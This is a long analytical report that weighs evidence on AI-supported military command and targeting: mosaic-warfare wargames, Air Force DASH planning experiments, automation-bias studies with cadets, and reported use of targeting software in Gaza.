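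## Does faster command win battles?

The fullest test of mosaic warfare so far is a series of three wargames that Clark and colleagues ran for the DARPA-funded study. In each game, set in about 2035, one American team fought with the forces and planning methods the Pentagon expected to have by then, and another fought the same battle with a mosaic force and its planning software. The two forces had roughly equal overall capability, so any difference in results should come from how they were built and commanded.

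### Three wargames set in 2035

The scenarios became harder as the series went on. In the first, the Americans evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. In the second, they had to confront a regional power that was attacking American allies, rescue hostages and recover nuclear material. In the third, they had to weaken a network of radars, missiles and air defences in Tanzania and Kenya, supported by warships and submarines in the Indian Ocean.

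The Traditional team organised itself as it liked and planned by hand. On the Mosaic team, a command cell set the strategy and divided the work among three planning cells. Each planning cell had a third of the mosaic units and a mock-up of the software that collects bids from units and offers three plans. Each turn covered two to six hours of fighting, and umpires ran the moves through a computer model against the enemy's scripted actions. The same moves always produced the same result, so luck in battle did not affect the outcome, though the skill of particular players still could have.

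The Mosaic cells issued orders sooner, and their planning times varied less. Players regarded the software's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that they could adjust while the Traditional planners were still assigning units to tasks. The Mosaic side also started more separate actions in each turn.

That last gap narrowed in the third game without new software. Returning players on the Traditional team had learned to leave more tactics to subordinate units. This worked until the team began to suffer losses and had to think about tactics again. It then took so long to plan its fifth turn that it had no time left for a sixth.

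Both teams started the third game by attacking in many places at once, hoping to overwhelm the enemy's commanders. The Mosaic team accepted poor odds at first and lost many units, most of them small or uncrewed. It then concentrated on the main missile sites. After damaging them, it spread out again to stop the enemy from rebuilding, and it reached its objectives after two of the game's three phases. The Traditional team lost an expensive ship or aircraft with each defeat, so it switched to one operation at a time and was still trying to weaken the enemy's launchers when the game ended.

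The Mosaic team lost more units in that game, but those units cost less than a third as much as the ones the Traditional team lost. The Mosaic team probably lost fewer people, since a destroyer carries hundreds of people and an uncrewed boat carries none. But the published comparison covers equipment costs, and Mosaic ground troops still had to go ashore to hunt for the remaining launchers.

These results call for caution, partly because nobody was playing the enemy and trying to win. Umpires sometimes changed the enemy's script in response to American moves, but a real commander might have jammed the links between the drones or held missiles back until the first wave of cheap units had passed. The Mosaic side also had more players in total, which may have helped it plan more actions. Clark and colleagues note that the larger team could also have been a disadvantage, since more people had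 to agree.

The game also assumed that logistics, communications and AI would work. Translation software let every unit exchange data with the others, the commander could regularly reach at least one unit in each force, and the small machines counted as expendable once they had arrived. These assumptions let the players concentrate on tactics, but removed many of the problems that could slow down a real mosaic force.

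Players also tended to accept the software's plans "without significant question or analysis". Clark and colleagues attribute this to the mock-up, which described units so simply that there was little to analyse. Players who asked how an unusual combination of units would operate could not get an answer from it. They often chose between plans by comparing a single score, although that score did not truly measure what the force could do. In a real war, the Mosaic cells might therefore have needed some of the time they saved to check their plans.

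### Small units or quick decisions?

The Mosaic team had both cheaper units and faster planning, so its success in the third game does not show which of the two helped. The games covered two of the four possible combinations of old or new forces with old or new planning methods.

| | Staff plans by hand | Software proposes plans |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional force | Traditional team | Not tried |
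| Mosaic force | Not tried | Mosaic team |

Clark and colleagues accept that the Traditional team might have planned faster with a tool that predicted how well a force would perform. They expect it would still have been slower than the Mosaic team, because its planners would have had to choose units and tactics themselves.

They give cheap units much of the credit in their description of the third game. The Traditional team gave up its simultaneous attacks because it could not sustain the losses. Faster decisions would not have replaced a sunken destroyer, though they might have let the team complete its sixth turn.

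In theory, small units could also help without any advantage in speed. *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game* (Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue, 2021) uses a classic problem from game theory in which two commanders divide their forces among several battlefields without seeing each other's choices. The larger force wins on each battlefield.

Suppose there are three battlefields and each side has a total strength of 6. One commander has two large units of strength 3, and the other has six small units of strength 1. The second commander sends four units to one field, chosen at random, and one to each of the others. If the first commander puts the large units on different fields, the second wins two of the three fields with a probability of two thirds. If the first commander puts both large units on the same field, the second always wins the other two.

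Grana and colleagues found that this kind of advantage shrinks as the forces grow, presumably because a commander with many large units can also divide the force finely. The advantage persists at any force size when units have several capabilities whose effects differ between battlefields. Both commanders in the game choose at the same time, so neither can win by deciding sooner.

Speed becomes relevant again when small units have to work together. RAND's *Modeling Rapidly Composable, Heterogeneous, and Fractionated Forces* (2021) describes another study for DARPA, which used a simulation in which each unit follows its own rules. It compared platforms that carry every capability with platforms that carry only some. Splitting the capabilities could increase the tempo against simple targets, which need only a few of them. Against more complex targets, it helped if something could coordinate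 the separate platforms effectively. RAND tried several ways of coordinating them and concluded that coordination was a critical need for future investment.

A made-up example shows why. Ten aircraft each carry a camera, a jammer and a missile, and a commander replaces them with thirty drones that carry one of these each. If ten jobs need only a camera, ten need only a jammer and ten need only a missile, the drones can do all thirty at once, while the aircraft need three rounds. But a job that needs all three capabilities takes three drones, so the drones can do only ten of those at a time, the same as the aircraft. If each drone has a 90% chance of arriving on time, all three arrive together with probability

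0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73%,

compared with 90% for one aircraft. Dividing a force into pieces can therefore make it worse at difficult jobs unless the planning software is good at bringing the pieces together.

Simulations often leave out the software that units would use to make decisions. In *Experimenting with the Mosaic Warfare Concept*, Cayirci, AlNabet and colleagues (2022) describe a Qatari simulator that can follow 40,000 units at up to 300 times real speed. They deliberately separated the general idea of a mosaic force from its decision software. This is a sensible way to study the force, but they warn that flaws in such software, or patchy communications, could lead to catastrophic outcomes. They did not design their first experiments to measure that danger.

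### Games with people on both sides

Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019), in War on the Rocks, describe two series of mosaic wargames in which people also played the enemy. Both had a stake in the work. Paschkewitz had managed the CSBA study at DARPA, and Jensen was an officer in the Army Reserve command that helped build the games' software.

In the first series, students at Marine Corps University fought twelve battles. The American side, outnumbered five to one, had to delay a motorised brigade until help could arrive. In six games it had a Marine battalion with a few aircraft, and in the other six it had a mosaic force of similar combat power, half of it uncrewed. The mosaic players sent drones ahead to circle the attackers and wear them down, and each time the enemy lost important equipment and its formation broke into smaller groups.

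That is a better result than beating a scripted opponent. But Jensen and Paschkewitz do not report how often the ordinary battalion did the same, so it is hard to tell how much the mosaic force added. The series also changed the commanders' forces rather than how quickly they made decisions.

The second series was a tournament of 30 one-hour battles in a simulated city. Teams of two to five officers commanded either a light infantry company or a motorised company with irregular fighters, and raced to seize important ground. Both sides could jam radios, send false signals and use an automated planning tool. The tournament came closest of all these games to Boyd's idea of two opponents each trying to decide and act faster than the other.

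The teams that did well moved fast enough to shock the enemy, usually along only two lines of advance. This is some evidence that speed wins, but good officers may be both faster and better at tactics. Most successful teams also had somebody who knew electronic warfare or communications.

The tournament also showed that adding drones and asking officers to manage their radio signals tended to overwhelm small command teams. Even a simplified display of those signals was often too much for most players. Teams that could not use the new equipment well fell back on conventional tactics and lost heavily in fights for individual buildings. In a real city, soldiers would die in those fights. This casts some doubt on the CSBA design, which expects junior officers without a staff to command more units than they do now, although a better planning tool might reduce their workload.

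Some of the deceptions worked, and the best was imitating a headquarters' radio traffic so that the enemy could not find the real headquarters. But several teams found that their elaborate decoys worked only if the other side understood the signals and reported them accurately. A complicated force may therefore not confuse an opponent who fails to notice the complexity.

### The DASH experiments

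The Air Force has compared planning software with human planners more directly, in two-week events called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Programmers watch military crews work without help and build tools for them. The organisers then compare results with and without the tools.

The task in the second sprint, in summer 2025, was to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. No commander could read that many, but Collins (2026) reports in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle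 Management* that the software also ranked them.

The department describes the accuracy of the software's options as on par with human performance. In one case, 70% of the recommendations were valid. The department says one change to the algorithm would have raised that figure above 90%. This is encouraging for two weeks' work, but it is easier to correct software after seeing its mistakes than to have it get new problems right.

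The third sprint, in September 2025, tested the planning of whole courses of action. Military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an air strike, finding somewhere to land aircraft whose base had been damaged, and protecting a disabled Navy ship adrift. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that the software produced plans in under a minute and that assessors judged 97% of the best tool's plans "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

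If those numbers held in a real headquarters, a cautious officer could spend ten minutes checking a machine's plan for mistakes and still finish in 11 minutes instead of 19. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the participants, thought some of the outputs were "about 80% solutions" and used them as a starting point.

The comparison favoured the software in several ways. It set the best of the tools built by seven teams against the people's typical performance. The company behind that tool had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material, as Colonel John Ohlund, who led the experiments, explains in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said, but the people, who received the same 20 or so pages of background, had to remember them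 under pressure.

Ohlund's team had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. They also had to work with unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they normally used. An experienced naval staff might have made a much better plan for the drifting ship.

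It was fair to put the people under stress, because real wars bring unfamiliar problems and staffs are often tired and rushed. But wars also bring false reports and missing data, which the best tool did not have to handle. The simulation could not fully include weather either, so organisers had to announce effects such as airfield closures manually. Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, the false statements that language models sometimes make up. But in other recent Air Force tests, planning software made subtle errors, according to Breaking Defense.

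Producing courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for turning a problem into a plan that units can carry out. If every step took 19 minutes by hand, the whole process would take 247 minutes. Doing one step in a minute would cut that to 229, a saving of about 7%. The steps surely differ in length, but a staff will need help with several of them before it is much faster overall.

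The Air Force began to test that in May 2026 with MASH, a larger experiment that brought together tools from the earlier sprints (Edwards, 2026, *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment*). Ohlund said the first results again showed much faster decisions, but the analysis was still going on (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*).

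Even a perfect score for viability would not show whether a plan would win. According to War on the Rocks, a viable plan is roughly one that could work with the fuel and forces available. An assessor can reject a plan in which the bombers run out of fuel, but cannot know how a clever enemy would respond to a plan that gives them enough. Ohlund listed risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces and the route as factors in the software's plans, but did not mention civilians.

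CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* has the same gap. It tests three designs for AI-supported staffs against a Chinese blockade, a missile and air campaign, and a landing. According to the findings reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025), smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options than large traditional ones, and produced them faster. The paper also stresses the need for officers who can check the software's recommendations and take over when the network fails.

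### What 3,500 hours achieved

The company with the best DASH tool could prepare its data before the test began, but the 82nd Airborne's brigade had to do that kind of work itself, before and during its deployment for the war with Iran. It spent 3,500 hours linking and testing equipment, equal to about nine weeks of full-time work for ten people. Afterward, it had only a partly digital kill chain, which the soldier writing in War on the Rocks describes as "too slow for combat operations".

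The soldier blames the difficulty of connecting and buying software, not its speed. The brigade's sensors, cloud services, targeting programs and fire direction systems came from projects with different purposes and timetables, and connecting any two of them took custom settings and repeated tests. Engineers were only sometimes available to help. Buying even modest software took months. A small change in how data moved between systems could take weeks of coordination, sometimes with offices at the top of the department. Faster planning software is of little use to a brigade while it waits weeks for permission to connect it.

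The soldier wants brigade commanders to be able to spend up to $50,000 on a piece of equipment or software and $100,000 on a technical contract, and wants divisions to approve more of the connections themselves. These proposals would give more power to units like the soldier's own, but the article covers the risks fairly. A hurried connection can let hackers in or corrupt the data that guides a weapon, so some of the delay protects troops and civilians.

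The brigade is only one case, but the Navy had a similar experience when it linked existing ships, aircraft and missiles for air defence. *Distributed Kill Chains*, a RAND study by O'Donoughue, McBirney and Persons, found that the project succeeded, partly because its engineers treated failed tests as a chance to learn. But it took many years, and the resulting chain was hard to change, operate or expand.

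A mosaic force would need far more of these connections and would have to change them during a battle. The Air Force is trying to make that easier. In a recent DASH sprint, it used a government-owned "orchestrator" program to run competing companies' tools together, according to Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*. Unlike the brigade, the companies in the sprint had operators and developers working on the same floor.

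### A test with an enemy who wants to win

There is strong evidence from CSBA's wargames and the DASH sprints that software can draft plans faster than people, and the difference in DASH was large. There is less evidence that the plans are better. The software only matched people in the second sprint, and in the third only the best tool, with well-prepared data, clearly beat them. None of these tests shows that deciding faster wins battles, because none varied decision speed while keeping everything else the same.

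A simple wargame could test whether faster command wins battles. Two groups of teams would command identical forces and receive identical plans from the same software. One group would get each plan after a minute and the other after 19 minutes, while the battle continued. If the first group won more often, its speed would be the reason. The organisers could repeat the comparison with a traditional force and a mosaic one, and add teams that plan by hand, to find out how much the cheap units and the software each contribute.

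The enemy would need human commanders with strong incentives to win and, in some of the games, their own planning software. These commanders should be able to jam links and plant false reports. Both sides would have the same number of people, and the organisers would assign players to teams at random so that the best officers did not all end up on the faster side.

Testing whether faster command wins battles would take many games. If speed raised a team's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, the organisers would need about 90 games at each speed to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. CSBA played three games. The Marine Corps University tournament fitted in 30 by limiting each to an hour, so one comparison would take about six tournaments of that size. Games that short suit a company fighting over a few streets, but the answer might be different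 for a long campaign across an ocean.

A wargame also assumes that the equipment works, so the Army would have to repeat the comparison in a field exercise, with a brigade using the systems it already owns and a live opposing force trying to disrupt them. The brigade should get no more engineers than it would have in a war.

Besides counting wins, the organisers should record how many soldiers on each side and how many civilians would have died. If a mosaic force won just as often with the slower plans, the Pentagon could buy the cheap units without rushing the people who command them. If the faster teams won more battles but also hit more homes and hospitals, commanders would at least know how much civilian harm came with the extra victories.

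## Do people still judge when a machine proposes and time is short?

The DASH experiments tested planning software, but they did not show whether an officer would notice when it proposed something wrong. The players in CSBA's wargames mostly accepted the software's plans unchanged. Psychologists have studied for decades how people work with automatic aids, and a few have recently run experiments with cadets and officers.

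Their results give critics of fast targeting some support, though less than they might expect. People follow wrong advice from machines, even when they could have spotted the mistake, and they rely on advice more when rushed. But it is less clear that haste makes them accept more of the machine's mistakes, and some people ignore advice that would have helped.

### How checking goes wrong

Suppose an officer spends a shift checking the yellow boxes that software draws around possible rocket launchers. The first 200 boxes are right, and the next one surrounds a lorry loaded with pipes.

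By then the officer may not be paying much attention. During the Second World War, British radar operators searching for submarines missed more contacts the longer they were on watch. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem by asking people to watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. After about half an hour, they missed noticeably more of the jumps.

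Automatic cues like the yellow boxes don't always help. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on spotting undersea threats, cues did not improve detection while people were alert. As people tired, their detection with the cues held steady, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

The officer may also lose track of the wider scene, which psychologists call a loss of situational awareness. Someone who expects the boxes to be right has little reason to look at the rest of the picture, such as the building site the lorry is heading for. Without that context, the officer has nothing to check a box against when it is wrong.

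If the officer then approves a strike on the lorry, that is an error of commission, while ignoring a real launcher because no box flagged it is an error of omission. Both are forms of automation bias, which better software does not necessarily prevent. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites an earlier review which found that people made more of these errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

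Relying more on software when time is short can be sensible. Suppose an officer is right 70% of the time after looking for a minute and 60% after five seconds, while the software is right 90% of the time in both cases. The officer should then rely on the software more when rushed. Haste does harm if it also makes the officer worse at catching the software's errors, so a good experiment has to measure how often officers follow the software separately from how often they accept its errors.

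### The Patriot shootdowns

The standard military case of automation bias comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. In early April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a radar-seeking missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

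Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe the two shootdowns as a cascade of human and machine failures. The Patriot's automated tracking and the system that identifies friendly aircraft both went wrong, and the organisation had got used to leaving the equipment on its automatic settings. It would therefore be unfair to blame the crews' psychology alone.

The comparison between the Patriot and today's targeting systems has limits. Patriot software followed fixed rules, whereas Maven uses models that learn from data, which makes its mistakes harder to predict. Talbert points out that the Patriot crews, unlike a commander in the triage trap, could see the evidence against the computer's classification, but they gave it too little weight. The crews also believed that a missile was coming at them, while a staff choosing targets for the next day usually has time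 to wait. Talbert still sees a common cause in the combination of tempo, display design and organisational pressure.

Crews can also wrongly reject a correct computer assessment. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement. Teaching crews to distrust their computers, which might have saved the Tornado, would not have prevented this error.

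### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on automation bias in security decisions. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants practised five times with feedback, then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten rounds. After their first answer, they usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. About half of the advice was wrong.

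People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points. But Horowitz and Kahn combined a shorter time limit and a more obscured aircraft into one measure of "difficulty", so the result does not show the effect of time pressure alone.

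Someone who has misidentified an aircraft should change their answer when given good advice, so the curve shows who relies on AI, not who misuses it. Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring misuse when they repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the original experiment, looking at easier rounds in which anyone could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

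The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two.

This may be good news about military education, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what people would score by guessing. A person who is guessing has a good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools. Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved that training made the difference.

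Doctors have done worse in a similar test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, so even they misjudged most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

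People in the aircraft experiment had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, a difference between the experiments that may matter for the design of military software. A Maven user sees the yellow box straight away, so the aircraft results may understate how often such a user would accept a wrong label.

### Adding a clock

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, varied only the viewing time. They showed 129 American adults pairs of photographs for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer from a simulated facial recognition system, then gave a final answer. The system was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this figure.

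| Viewing time | Correct before advice | Correct after advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% |

The aid helped most when people had the least time. Cutting the time from 10 seconds to 2 lowered performance by about 5 percentage points without the aid and about 2 with it. This supports advocates of decision support, who say that good software makes quick decisions safer. The extra benefit under time pressure was statistically clear but small. Its partial eta squared, the share of variation a factor accounts for once the other factors are set aside, was 0.03.

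People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs after a two-second look and on 14.8% after ten seconds. Part of that difference arises because people who are wrong more often also disagree more often with an accurate aid, so they have more chances to change their answers.

On the pairs that the system got wrong, people's accuracy fell after they saw its verdict, by 44% of the initial score at 2 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. Critics of speed would predict this pattern, but it was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment had little chance of showing whether the pattern was real. An earlier version with an easier set of faces also found no significant effects.

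*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) summarises two other experiments that give the critics more support. In one, people screened luggage X-rays in either 4.5 or 9 seconds. They performed worse under the shorter limit with or without an aid, and when they had the aid, they agreed with many of its incorrect recommendations. In the other, people used automated advice to assign uncrewed vehicles to missions. They caught fewer errors in the advice when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25.

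### Deciding whether to attack

In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), researchers at the Royal Military Academy of Belgium had cadets play drone operators who decided whether to attack when civilians might be at risk. The cadets sometimes had advice from an aggressive AI and sometimes from a cautious one. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible with both AIs. An engineer who sets how cautious the software is may therefore affect how often its users attack.

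Salatino and colleagues then also varied the time, giving 36 cadets and officers either 15 or 4 seconds to decide, with and without AI advice. Participants attacked 96% of the time when an attack was clearly justified, 2% when it was clearly wrong, and 60% in difficult cases, where attacking could kill civilians and holding back could mean losing allied soldiers. The researchers report no effect of either the advice or the time limit on these rates, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest one.

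Participants also rated how responsible they felt for each decision, from −100 to 100. AI advice lowered the average from 75.2 to 69.1, and the shorter time limit lowered it from 73.3 to 70.8. The partial eta squared values were 0.25 and 0.18, which psychologists usually call large. These values reflect how consistently people's ratings moved, which was fairly consistent, but the changes were small and people still felt mostly responsible. They gave each rating after seeing a picture of the result, so a bad outcome may have affected it too.

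*Split-Second Decisions*, a preprint, tested the combination of bad advice and haste more directly by making some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong. Cadets and officers were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. Time pressure did not increase this effect. The researchers had expected it to, which makes the result more credible. But the task is so similar to the one Salatino and colleagues used that the two studies may share participants, and it would be unwise to count them as separate confirmations.

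A human adviser may sway people nearly as easily as a machine does. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human assistant. The cadets then faced a dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice. When their assistant recommended minimising total deaths, at the civilians' expense, 49% of those with a robot changed their answer, as did 48% of those with a human. The assistant then recommended protecting civilians. Of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer.

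Tossell and colleagues had no group that went without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answer simply because they were asked again. The result still poses a problem for critics who compare machine advice with unaided human judgement, because a commander without software would still have a staff making recommendations. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people also followed a thoroughly tested human analyst slightly more often than an AI with the same description.

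### Ignoring good advice

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found people who seemed to ignore the machine. The researchers showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy film clips of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a gun and had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some labels were wrong.

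Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. There was room for improvement, since in one set of clips the trainees were much less likely to decide correctly when the stranger was carrying a camera instead of a rifle, but correct labels did not measurably help. Dobos and colleagues had warned them that the labels could be wrong, which may have persuaded them to rely on what they saw. The experiment was also too small to rule out a moderate effect.

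Kahn and colleagues report a much larger figure for ignored advice. Both cadets and the public, they write, rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That probably exaggerates people's distrust. The figure for cadets is a share of 516 trials, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice:

236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44% = 519.

The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and there was nothing to change.

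The face-matching experiment provides better evidence. Participants would have scored 92.3% by always copying the system, but they averaged 78.9% after seeing its advice. Over 78 pairs, that is ten or eleven more mistakes than the system made alone. Participants knew how accurate the system was, yet it was usually right when they overruled it. Hua and colleagues note that other researchers have found the same shortfall in luggage screening and searching medical images.

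In this face-matching experiment, the human check made the results worse. That alone is not a reason for militaries to remove the check on strikes, because wrongly approving a strike can do more harm than wrongly rejecting one. A reviewer who rejects strikes on ten real launchers and stops one on a clinic may have done the job well. But that depends on the reviewer recognizing the mistaken strike, and the participants were also bad at catching the system's errors.

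Human and machine can do better together than either does alone if each judges separately and a formula combines their answers, as Hua and colleagues point out. Suppose a person and a program each feel sure about half of all images. Each is right 95% of the time when sure and 65% of the time when unsure, so each scores 80% overall. If the images that puzzle one are no more likely to puzzle the other, at least one of them will be sure about three quarters of the images. Following whichever is surer gives

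(0.75 × 95%) + (0.25 × 65%) = 87.5%.

This works only if people know when they are likely to be wrong, and the face-matching participants had some idea. Before they received advice, they were right 74% of the time when they felt definite and 57% when they were guessing. The person must also decide before seeing the machine's answer, which takes time. And the formula would determine the final decision, which the ICRC would not accept for an attack. A military could instead call in a second reviewer whenever the person and the program disagree.

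### What might help

Training is the usual remedy, and West Point's results are the best sign that it works. Evidence from radiologists suggests that long experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none, so a day's introduction to the software might make officers trust it too much. This is a guess, because the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and none of them took a course.

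Telling people how reliable a system is did not lead them to judge well in either experiment that tried it. Participants in Hua and colleagues' experiment knew the system's exact accuracy and still overruled it too often. The Australian trainees heard that labels could be wrong and apparently disregarded them all.

Explaining a machine's output does not always help people judge it. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found designs work best when they get users to think critically and check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The fluency of language models may make critical checking harder. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians using an advanced model showed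 significant automation bias in their diagnoses. But *Augmentation or erosion?* found no direct test of whether fluent language causes this bias.

Talbert proposes hiding the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgement, so that seeing a figure like "94%" doesn't determine that judgement. The face-matching results indirectly support this. When the system was wrong, people who had been definite about their first answer switched to its answer 6.7% of the time, compared with 33% for people who had been guessing. A first judgement therefore seems to protect people from the system's errors mainly when they have seen enough to be confident in it, so writing down a guess after two seconds would probably do little.

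Talbert also wants strikes to be approved by someone who didn't find the target, and wants that person to state in one sentence why the target qualifies at that moment. Questioning a target should be as easy as approving it, because busy people will approve if approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. The ideas are sensible, but Talbert presents no trials of them and expects people under pressure to find ways round them.

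None of these experiments tested a forced pause either. The closest evidence comes from giving people more time to decide. Increasing the time from 4 seconds to 15 had no reported effect on decisions to attack, and increasing it from 2 to 10 raised final accuracy in face matching by about 2 percentage points. A pause will probably help more if the reviewer sees something new, such as a fresh image of the lorry.

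### From cadets to combat

Most of the military participants in these experiments were cadets. Salatino and colleagues' group included officers, but its average age was 26 and the results do not separate officers from cadets. A colonel who has run a targeting staff might catch errors a cadet would miss, but might also have seen the software be right so often that checking it feels like a waste of time.

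The experiments also leave out most of what makes combat hard. Nobody dies if a participant answers wrongly, no superior is waiting for the decision, and no enemy plants decoys to fool the software. Real stakes might make people more careful, or the stress might push them towards the most readily available answer, as it seems to have done on the *Vincennes*.

The combat evidence consists of a few disasters, which investigators studied because they went wrong. Nobody opens an inquiry into automation bias when a Patriot crew trusts its computer and destroys a real missile. The shootdowns show that crews can fail by trusting a machine that is wrong, but not how often this happens or how many of the same crews' correct decisions also depended on trusting it.

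The machine's advice was also wrong far more often in the experiments than it may be in a working system. About half of the advice was wrong in the aircraft task, 30% in the main part of the mammogram study and 8% in face matching. If military software is wrong once in 200 times, an officer could go most of a shift without seeing an error. Earlier research linked consistently accurate aids to more automation bias, and Mackworth's observers began to miss rare signals after half an hour. To find out how often an officer would catch the lorry loaded with pipes, researchers would need to watch officers work whole shifts instead of showing them a dozen 20-second clips.

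## What fast targeting did in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used AI-supported targeting on a large scale. Unlike the experiments, these wars involved real stakes, tired staffs and enemies. But neither military has published much about how its staff used the software, so many details come from anonymous officers and officials.

### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military used a program called the Gospel to find buildings and other structures to target in Gaza, and another called Lavender to find people. The military has described the Gospel on its website as a way to produce targets quickly, with an analyst checking the recommendations. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, said that an AI-supported system produced 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza. Analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

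Much less is publicly known about Lavender. The main account comes from +972 Magazine, which published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in April 2024. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to an armed group. It was trained on data about known militants to identify people with similar traits, such as often changing phones or sharing a chat group with a militant. Early in the war, it reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

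According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% were right, and then let its staff rely on the list. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had little or no connection to an armed group. The military has not said how many people on the list it attacked.

Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name, mostly checking that it belonged to a man, because the armed groups had no women fighters. This check would not catch a man marked by mistake because he shared a militant's name or had inherited a militant's old phone. At that rate, one officer could check all 37,000 names on the list in about 206 hours, or just over 17 twelve-hour shifts.

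The Israeli military rejected this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of people approved for attack. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The dispute is partly about wording, since a database that gathers intelligence on each person can also help to rank them. The disagreement over checking matters more, but both sides could be telling the truth, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Six unnamed people are weak evidence about an entire army, although they said they had worked with these systems themselves. Records of what each reviewer saw, and for how long, could settle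 the matter, but the military has not released any.

Even if the officers are right, the deaths in Gaza are a poor measure of the effect of faster targeting, because a staff that picked targets by hand under the same rules would also have killed whole families. The officers said that commanders would accept 15 to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior one. The army often attacked people at home, after another program reported that they had arrived, and used unguided bombs on junior militants to save more expensive bombs.

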